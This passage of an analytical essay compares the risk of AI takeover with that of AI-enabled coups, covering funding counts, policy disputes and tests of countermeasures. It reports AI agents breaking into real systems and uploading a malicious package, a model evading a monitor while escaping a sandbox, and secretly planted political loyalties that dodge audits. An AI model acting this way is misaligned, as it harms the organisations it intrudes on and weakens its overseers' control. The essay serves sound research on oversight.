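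An elected government also has good reason not to want a private company secretly deciding what its army can do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is close to the fear of secret loyalties. But Anthropic's restrictions were stated openly in its contracts, and the company says that operational decisions belong to the military.

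Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in support of their competitor, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Their support didn't win the case, but an automated company or army would no longer employ people like them.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Amodei was at a White House lunch with Trump and other technology executives. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Trump signed it too. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* lists its four parts:

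- an external auditor to assess whether a company's controls work
- an independent committee of the board to receive the auditors' reports
- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, so that they don't break into other systems
- an internal team to check that all of this is working

Trump called the safety commitment between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding". Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it and noted that Trump still opposed federal legislation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

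Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in early December the six companies accepted deadlines. They are to hire auditors and form the internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January. They also aim to hold the first board review by 31 January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the promises remain voluntary.

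The commitment mainly addresses models that misbehave. An auditor with enough access from the company might also find a secret loyalty in a model, but none of the commitment's four parts limits what an executive or a president may order an obedient model to do. The board committee is the only part that might restrain a chief executive. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) criticises the arrangement because no public authority receives the reports. He also describes a separate plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to set up their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents.

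Governments and large industries often make voluntary deals, and one of the signatories was suing the administration at the time, so the lunch and the one-page promise are not evidence of an alliance to seize power. The episode does show that the government has been willing to leave oversight to the companies. It can intervene forcefully, as it did against Anthropic, but so far it has done so to remove a company's restrictions on the government's use of AI.

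### Models that the public cannot use

Companies have also begun to hold back their strongest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in October, produced by a model it had not released.

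This is a mild form of the exclusive access that Forethought worries about. Both companies were open about having such models, and Anthropic has a good reason for holding them back. But if a pause on release lasts longer than the 14-day wait, Anthropic's own researchers can use models that the public cannot buy, which widens the gap between the company and everyone else.

Cotra proposes two remedies. The first, which would conflict directly with Anthropic's pause, would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. That would stop a company from getting far ahead in secret, but it would also give criminals a model that can find flaws in important software. A compromise might give governments and vetted outside researchers early access. The second remedy is to train models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive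 from secretly changing this. Companies could still delay a release for safety. Both remedies require somebody outside the company to check compliance.

### AI systems that broke into real computers

The main observations about AI takeover come from 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their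 models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

Görgen lists intrusions by OpenAI's agents into an Australian government health portal in June and into Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company hadn't noticed this access, which Transluce, an independent lab, discovered. Another intrusion followed on 20 September, weeks after OpenAI announced new safeguards.

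These incidents show that AI agents can break into real organisations without anyone intending it, that they can ignore signs that they should stop, and that their developers may not notice for months. A takeover would need all three, which were still speculative a few years ago.

An AI would also need a motive to take over, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The models in Anthropic's four cases were carrying out their assigned tasks, but against the wrong targets. Nobody found them gathering resources for later or trying to avoid being switched off. Such errors can be dangerous, but they aren't evidence of a motive to take over.

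The lack of concealment is mildly reassuring. Suppose that a model with hidden ambitions would try to conceal its actions in three incidents out of ten, and a merely reckless one never would. Four incidents without concealment would then be about four times as likely if the models were merely reckless than if they had hidden ambitions. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because all four incidents involved models from one company, a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide anything, and investigators are less likely to learn about an incident that a model concealed well.

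In the Australian case, OpenAI was slow to disclose an intrusion. According to Görgen, the company learned of it in August, told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and then left the intrusion off a list of incidents it published days later. This matters for both risks, because outsiders can't respond to a misaligned model or a scheming executive if the company controls what they hear.

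### How far each record is from a catastrophe

The two bodies of evidence stop at different points.

| Stage | Small group of people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting power | Common throughout history | Not found in Anthropic's four cases |
| Plotting in secret | 281 known conspiracies since 1945 | Not found in Anthropic's four cases |
| Breaking into real systems | Routine for criminals and states | Several cases in 2026 |
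| Taking over a country | 472 successful coups since 1945 | Never |
| Doing so with AI in place of human supporters | Never | Does not apply |
| Controlling the world | Never | Never |
| Making that control permanent | Never | Never |

There is much more historical evidence about human takeover than about AI takeover. History shows that some people want absolute power and would kill to get it. But nearly all of this evidence comes from weak states and from coups that depended on soldiers, so it is of little help in judging the new part of the argument, that AI could make such a takeover possible in a strong democracy, and then worldwide.

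The AI incidents fall far short of a takeover, but they involve the technology in question. The systems are also improving quickly, so a record from 2026 could be out of date within a year. The important question is whether more capable systems will move from recklessness to a lasting desire for control, as some researchers expect. The incidents are equally compatible with that outcome and with systems that keep making careless mistakes but never develop such a desire.

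The number of stages without a precedent therefore doesn't show which catastrophe is more likely. Human takeover has fewer, but one of them, overthrowing a mature democracy with machines in place of human supporters, might be harder than all the stages people have already passed. The missing evidence may also arrive at different times. A test could, as soon as next month, catch a model hiding a break-in, and researchers would have time to respond, but the first clear evidence that AI can replace a plotter's human supporters might be a successful coup.

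## Counts and survey experiments: how neglected each risk is

Davidson's claim that coups are much more neglected than AI takeover should be easier to check than any forecast. Several organisations have tried to count the people and dollars going to each problem. Their figures support Davidson if only work on AI is counted, but AI takeover could be getting anywhere from about 5 to about 140 times the resources that coups get.

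### Work aimed at power concentration

80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who are trying to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million, and some private funding whose amount it did not give.

That round was the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which opened in 2024 and supported 13 projects. Projects could last up to three years, so the round probably paid out less than $4 million in any one year. Few of the projects are about coups. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup are investigating how AI companies gain political influence. The Institute for Security and Technology is working out when antitrust agencies should take national security into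 account. The Center for AI Safety is soliciting research on safeguards that users can't remove from freely available models, which many people would call AI safety. The institute's description of the problem also includes a scenario in which no human is in charge, so even the smallest figure anyone cites for power concentration reflects some concern with AI takeover.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026), which closed on 2 July, is narrower than the earlier round and may be larger. Longview wanted work on how a small group might use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, not on "adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". The twelve areas include detecting secret loyalties, training AI to follow the law and deciding who should command autonomous weapons. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year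 but gave no total. Twenty grants averaging $1 million a year would total $20 million a year, five times the entire earlier round.

Other funders give smaller sums. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that lists power concentration as one of six concerns. If the fund divided the money equally among them and spent it over five years, power concentration would receive about €1.7 million a year. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* names eight teams that will study corporate power in AI, each with a grant of up to $70,000. The fund chose them from 201 applicants, so this research seems to be limited by a lack of money rather than a lack of interest.

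### Work aimed at AI safety

Nobody publishes a count for AI takeover alone. The available counts are for AI safety, which also covers problems such as the misuse of AI to make weapons.

Philanthropy is the best documented part. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Giving has grown very fast. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, report that Coefficient had given the field $330 million in total by 2023.

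The 2026 figure is uncertain. It includes $1 billion that Coefficient has set aside for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's public database shows only about $287 million of relevant grants so far this year, though it omits at least $240 million that Coefficient has announced. Replacing the $1 billion with those two sums would lower the total for all funders to about $1.4 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate that also covers biological defences and the effects of AI on young people. Some money is counted twice because one funder on the list gives to another, which then passes it on. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* used the growth of a total on Longview's website to project about $350 million of giving for 2026, and the current version lists $200 million.

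About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work. The count has errors in both directions. It listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, perhaps a quarter of whom work on risks from advanced AI, and 10 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a member put the number at 18. It also included Forethought and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, so the AI safety total already includes some people who work on concentrated power.

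About 135 of the 1,100 were at government institutes: 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, and chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in the fund's first round. The fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the philanthropic funders on Manifund's list, so adding the £27 million to the philanthropic total as government money would count part of it twice.

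Company spending is the hardest to estimate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that about 373 people work on safety at four leading AI companies, or 3.4% of their staff. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The 2025 count of the whole field listed only 25 at OpenAI. Hiring may explain some of that eightfold difference, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of a safety job. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a rough online estimate, puts all safety spending worldwide at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and spending on making AI more capable at over $100 billion. The safety range already looks too low for 2026, but safety spending is still small compared with capabilities spending, so AI takeover is neglected too.

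### Projects that serve both aims

Audits for hidden goals help against both risks, whether a model picked up the goal by accident or an executive planted it, so it is unclear which risk to count them under.

One solution is to divide the money between causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a tally of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, assigned each of 89 organisations to one or two causes before adding up the totals. This is useful for seeing how a fund split its budget, but less suitable for judging neglectedness, which depends on how much effort already goes into a problem. A $1 million audit that would catch either kind of hidden goal is $1 million of work against each, so counting half a million towards each would make both problems look more neglected than they are.

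The overlap could easily be larger than all the dedicated work. If 5% of the 2025 philanthropic money went to audits, computer security and other projects that would also hinder a plotter, that would be $28 million, seven times the Future of Life Institute's round. Nobody has measured the share. The money would also have to be counted at less than its full value, because an executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model might control what the auditors could see, whereas a company whose model went wrong by accident would usually want them to find the fault.

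### Courts, antitrust and journalism

Much larger sums go to institutions that restrain power in general. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal courts received about $8.6 billion. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's antitrust division together received about $660 million, and the National Endowment for Democracy, which supports democratic groups abroad, received about $315 million. Press Forward, a coalition of donors to local news, has promised $500 million over five years. These add up to roughly $9.7 billion a year for one country, not counting state courts or what newspapers spend on their own reporting.

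Very little of the work of federal judges and the Federal Trade Commission bears on AI-enabled coups. Judges spend most of their time on ordinary crimes and lawsuits, and the commission also pursues consumer fraud. Some of the work is relevant, though, because a court can order a president to stop an action.

Some money for public-interest work on AI falls between this general spending and the dedicated grants. Cummings (2026) reports in *Humanity AI's First $18M* that ten foundations pledged $500 million in October 2025 to a joint fund, Humanity AI, to be spent over five years. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first recipients. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). A project to involve local communities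 in decisions about AI received $3 million, and the fund kept $10 million for an open call. Granted AI (2026), a website for grant applicants, notes that no technical AI safety group was among the recipients.

### How large the gap is

The table compares the $566 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025 with five ways of counting work against concentrated power. For simplicity, it counts the $4 million round as one year's spending.

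| What counts as work on power concentration | Dollars a year | AI safety dollars for each one |
|---|---|---|
| The Future of Life Institute's round | $4 million | 140 |
| 36 people at an assumed $200,000 each | $7 million | 79 |
| The round plus 5% of AI safety money | $32 million | 18 |
| The round plus a fifth of Humanity AI's pledge | $104 million | 5 |
| US courts, antitrust, democracy aid and local news grants | $9.7 billion | 0.06 |

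The last row reverses the comparison, but only because it counts the full cost of work such as a bankruptcy judge's as spending on preventing coups. If 1% of that spending counted, the ratio would return to between 5 and 6. The definitions in the third and fourth rows seem the most reasonable to me, since they include work that plainly helps and leave out work that helps only by accident.

The strength of the neglectedness argument depends on which row is used. Hadshar remarks that power concentration could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction and still compete with it as a priority. If the two problems are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic, this holds only on the first row. On the same assumptions, Davidson's weaker claim, that coups deserve attention even if a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, holds on the first three rows but not on the fourth.

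The AI safety side of the ratio is uncertain too. If each of Olson's 373 company employees cost $1 million a year, including computing, every ratio would rise by about two-thirds. If only half of the philanthropic money went to work on AI takeover, every ratio would halve. The ratio by headcount is middling, at about 31 to 1 (1,100 people against perhaps 36).

### How quickly new donors could close it

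Philanthropic funding for AI safety is on course to more than triple in a year, so funding for work on power concentration has to grow just as fast to keep the ratio between them from rising. If Longview's call added $20 million a year to the original $4 million, the 2026 ratio would be 77 to 1 instead of 140 to 1.

The value of another dollar would change faster than the ratio. With logarithmic returns, a sixfold rise in spending means the next dollar for work on power concentration does a sixth as much good as before. The next dollar for AI safety would do a little under a third as much good as before. A donor who gave in 2027 because they read in 2025 that work on power concentration had received only $4 million could be relying on a badly outdated figure.

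Bringing the ratio down to 10 to 1 would take about $185 million a year. Coefficient Giving could supply that with less than a fifth of its 2026 allocation, and donations expected from Anthropic's staff could enlarge either field. Funders can also give more than they expect to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the Freedom track, one of three in its 2026 round, to distribute $2–4 million, but the track ended up with $31 million.

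Staffing may grow more slowly than funding. The Coefficient grantmaker who considered concentrated power at least as great a risk as AI takeover hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on concentrated power by 2027, but expected "rough going for the first 50". If that tenfold increase happened and the whole AI safety field grew at technical AI safety's recent rate of about 21% a year, the headcount ratio would fall from 31 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1.

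### The charge that extinction crowds out corporate power

Some critics, including Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI Now Institute, think corporate power gets too little attention partly because extinction gets so much. In their view, a few companies already do serious harm by exploiting workers, taking people's data and gathering power that nobody voted to give them. They argue that predictions about rogue superintelligence draw journalists, donors and legislators away from those harms and towards ones that may never happen.

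The critics add that talk of extinction makes the companies stronger. It appeals to investors, because a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Legislators turn for advice to the people who built it, who seem to be the only ones who understand it, and those people can recommend self-regulation. A future disaster also has no present victims who could sue.

Such complaints reached a wide audience in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and critics in the *Washington Post* who accused believers of obsessing over one catastrophe and ignoring others. Such critics may still think AI is dangerous. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the people's consent, and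 someone worried about AI takeover could fully agree.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each premise of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For each supposed effect of such talk, such as more investment or more influence for executives, it asks whether the talk is the cause and whether the effect is a distraction. The investment claim is weak, since companies would have invested heavily anyway in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The paper also finds that companies talk a good deal about immediate harms, because those damage their brands. It concedes that executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could well be a distraction.

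The White House commitment of September 2026 partly fits the critics' account, since it deals mainly with misbehaving models and not with what executives may order obedient models to do. But AI agents had been breaking into real computers all summer, and those break-ins may explain the focus on misbehaviour better than talk of extinction does.

The grants also complicate the charge, because concern about extreme risks led to funding for scrutiny of corporate power. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction, paid for the first public round of grants on power concentration. Its *2025 Grants* include support for an initiative on the relationship between large technology companies and governments. Critics could fairly reply that the funders still define the problem. Longview's call, for example, excludes existing inequalities, so a group documenting how AI companies treat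 their workers today might not qualify.

### What headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public. They ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by political views and gender.

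Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

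The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
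| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing immediate harm as well. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

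The −0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third study did not reproduce it, and that study's estimate is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. If the headlines distracted anyone, the effect was probably slight.

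But reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. The published results are also about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, with no separate result for corporate power.

### Why concern is not a budget

A person can become more afraid of rogue AI without caring less about biased algorithms, but a foundation can spend a dollar only once, a graduate can take only one full-time job, and a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for antitrust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms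 less visible.

Concern also doesn't reliably lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction warnings are unlikely to be drawing much of voters' attention away from other risks. They could still sway the few donors and officials who decide what gets money and time.

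There is little evidence that funding for work on AI takeover crowds out funding for work on concentrated power. Humanity AI's founders, which include the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations, made their pledge while AI safety philanthropy was growing quickly, and they are not the donors who pay for most AI safety work. It is unlikely that AI Now lost a grant because Moskovitz and Tuna cared about AI takeover. The disparity is still large, since Coefficient's $160 million grant to one AI safety organisation, Resolution, was 320 times what AI Now received from Humanity AI. Crowding out seems more likely among newly rich donors who have not yet chosen a cause.

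Whether AI safety draws people away from work on concentrated power probably depends on their profession. A lawyer who reads 80,000 Hours might choose AI safety policy over antitrust, which would be a loss to antitrust. But few mathematicians who take up alignment would otherwise have become antitrust lawyers.

Legislators' time is the hardest to judge. Campos and Schiff write that the AI ethics movement, which concentrates on issues like bias and inequality, has had unusual success in getting governments' attention, and that official AI strategies very often have long sections on ethics. But those sections take governments little effort to write, so a better test would be whether hearings and enforcement cases about AI companies' market power became rarer after warnings of extinction reached the front pages in 2023.

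## Tests and policy proposals: how tractable each risk is

80,000 Hours finds it hard to say how tractable power concentration is, meaning how much of the problem extra effort would solve, because so few people have tried to solve it. Researchers have since begun to test some of the proposed countermeasures.

Experiments can show whether a countermeasure works technically, but not whether companies and governments would adopt it or whether it would last once someone powerful wanted to remove it. Removal is a particular concern for measures against concentrated power, because the people they are meant to restrain could often remove them.

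### How the countermeasures would work

Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Under these rules, models would follow the law even when a senior official ordered otherwise, and models that do AI research would refuse to plant secret loyalties. If the rules are public, outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised. Developers could put the same rules into their contracts with governments.

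Written rules don't help if somebody has secretly trained a model to ignore them, so auditors would question the model, examine its training data and read its training code. Security inside the company should also make tampering harder. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to catch disloyal insiders. Forethought adds that the security has to hold against senior executives, which is unusual because a company's security staff normally work for them.

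Another group of measures would stop a few people from keeping the best AI to themselves. A legislature or court with strong AI of its own could check what the president's systems were doing. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) compares this with dividing an army so that no one commander can seize power, but adds that the division helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, three suppliers offer little protection if one ministry can switch off the data centres that run all their systems.

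Companies would also disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, so that a large unexplained project would stand out. Whistleblower protection would let employees report such a project without losing their jobs. This protection needs no new technology, but it stops working once AI has replaced the employees. Outsiders stationed inside the company might partly take over their role. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists evaluators with the same access as employees among Amodei's proposals for new laws.

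### Whether models refuse

*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building a system of mass surveillance. Other AI models graded the answers. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. In the hardest tests, where the request looked harmless by itself and only its context revealed the purpose, all five models complied almost every time.

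That failure matters because anyone planning a coup would need help with thousands of ordinary-looking tasks. A model that judges each task separately could refuse to help arrest a dissident but still correct the list of addresses used to make the arrests.

Those models are several generations old. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post about a later run with 20 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. The post also says Llama can barely code, so the most compliant model may not be the most useful to a plotter.

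*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with changing who holds power and 192 sensitive requests that would not change who holds it.

| What the user wants | Share refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
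| To gain power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

None of the requests involved illegal or harmful means, and many resembled ordinary ambition, such as wanting a superior's job. A model that refused them all would be useless, so the 23.6% refusal rate does not measure how often models respond correctly. The effect of scale is more informative. Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual but 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society, and they showed no such trend on requests that shifted no power.

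Less encouragingly, Martorell and colleagues detected no difference in how newcomers and already dominant users were treated within any single type of request, and only a modest difference when they pooled the types. A good safeguard against concentrated power should probably be stricter with people who already have a lot of it.

Models were also more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which might slightly hinder an AI takeover as well. But the researchers recorded only each model's first reply, with reasoning turned off. In a preliminary check of eight models, turning reasoning on made refusals less common.

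Neither experiment covers the people Forethought worries about most, who are insiders with special access to a model. Hall points out that talking to the public version can't reveal what an insider could make the model do. A company's leaders can order a version that doesn't refuse. Training models to refuse therefore protects mainly against customers, unless other safeguards prevent the owners from changing the model.

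### Whether audits find planted loyalties

Hadshar had described the early demonstrations of secret loyalties as easy to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built secret loyalties that are not easy to detect. They trained three fairly small models to favour a particular politician by encouraging users to act on extreme views when doing so would help the politician. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger the behaviour, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not.

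Auditors with different amounts of information about the loyalty then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal it. Those who didn't know which politician the models favoured found nothing, even when they knew what triggered the loyalty. Those who knew the politician succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and method. An automated auditing tool couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones until it was told both who the politician was and what triggered the loyalty.

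These low rates may be less discouraging for an audit aimed at coups, because there would be few suspects, including the company's chief executive and the head of state. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 attempts would expose it about 96% of the time. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that doesn't reveal the loyalty when asked one question may not reveal it when asked similar ones. When harmless examples made up most of the training data, no method succeeded more than once in 30 attempts, and most never succeeded.

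Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random examples for how concerning they were.

| Share of training data that was planted | Planted examples among those with the top concern rating |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 |

The counts are tiny, but one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation. The result supports the hope that planting a loyalty would leave traces in the data.

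A real attacker might need far fewer examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A random sample of 100 documents from a collection of millions would almost certainly miss them, so a monitor would have to read everything. It would also need the complete collection, which a guilty executive would want to withhold. Reliable records of a model's training data are therefore as important as the monitor.

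Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that look inside a model, and they think these may do better. Banerjee and Aarne think data audits, model audits, internal security and monitoring during use are all badly underdeveloped, and they doubt that market incentives alone will fix this. That suggests more funding could still bring easy improvements, but it doesn't show that any of the methods will work against a very capable model.

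### Alignment and oversight

Many more people work on alignment, and they have made some measurable progress. *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model improved on essentially all safety measures in an audit of about 2,300 sessions. The final version also took far fewer reckless actions than earlier ones. However, in about 29% of the audit transcripts, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on that suspicion.

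Safeguards against misuse have improved too, although every system the UK's AI Security Institute tested was still vulnerable. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

AI models are getting harder to monitor. On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which states that "Alignment is not solved". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from one of AISI's experiments. Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox,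 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, and about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The experiment used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The results show that the model can evade a monitor, but they don't measure its inclination to do so. Still, people who use monitoring because they can't yet guarantee that a model has good motives can rely on it less than they could a year ago.

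Another approach is to delay dangerous capabilities. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does work at other companies.

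Repeated waits have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of developers waiting before using each new system for their own research. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous system, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If that is right, these measures are far too weak by themselves.

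### Who would adopt the measures

80,000 Hours is hopeful that protections will be adopted, because preventing extreme concentration of power is in the interest of almost everyone, including most people in power, who might otherwise lose to their rivals. Forethought likewise argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections while they don't know who would win.

Suppose, for illustration, that a powerful person values their present position at 100, becoming sole ruler at 150, and living under another ruler at 0. If they have a one in ten chance of winning an unrestrained contest, its expected value to them is only 15, so they should support limits on everyone. They should prefer the contest only if their chance of winning is above two-thirds. At most one person can have a chance that high, so almost everyone should want limits.

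The exception is the frontrunner, who probably runs the leading AI company or country and whose cooperation matters most. Ambitious people also tend to overrate their chances, so several could each believe they were the frontrunner. A frontrunner can win others over by promising them a share of the power. Ordinary citizens have the clearest interest in preventing this, but each of them benefits from protections whether or not they help secure them, and by then they may be unable to follow events.

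Not even the frontrunner gains if a misaligned AI takes over, so people oppose safety measures against AI takeover mainly because of the cost, because they fear falling behind, or because they doubt the danger. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. As many insiders seem unlikely to publicly ask for limits on their own chief executives.

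AI takeover may therefore be politically easier to prevent than concentrated power, but the science looks harder. Buying military AI from several suppliers to limit concentrated power requires no scientific breakthrough, whereas nobody knows how to align a superhuman system with high confidence. Secret loyalties fall somewhere between the two, because finding one in a very capable model is much like finding a goal that the model picked up by accident.

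### Whether the measures would survive

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that a single person cannot remove some of them, such as government oversight or terms of service that the software enforces. Others will be harder to abandon once they work well and people understand why they exist. Some leaders might never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity.

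The last reply is persuasive about opportunists but not about someone who already has a plan. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also shows how weak a contract can be, since the government could replace the company with other suppliers. Having several suppliers protects a state against one disloyal company, but it also makes it easier for the state to drop a company whose rules it dislikes. Laws that impose the same rules on every supplier would stop the state from escaping those rules by switching suppliers, as long as the legislature and courts could enforce the laws against the executive.

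A safeguard can be useful even if it eventually fails. If a president had to order engineers to remove a legal restriction from thousands of military robots, the order would alert many people to the danger, and they might still have time to respond.

### How efforts could backfire

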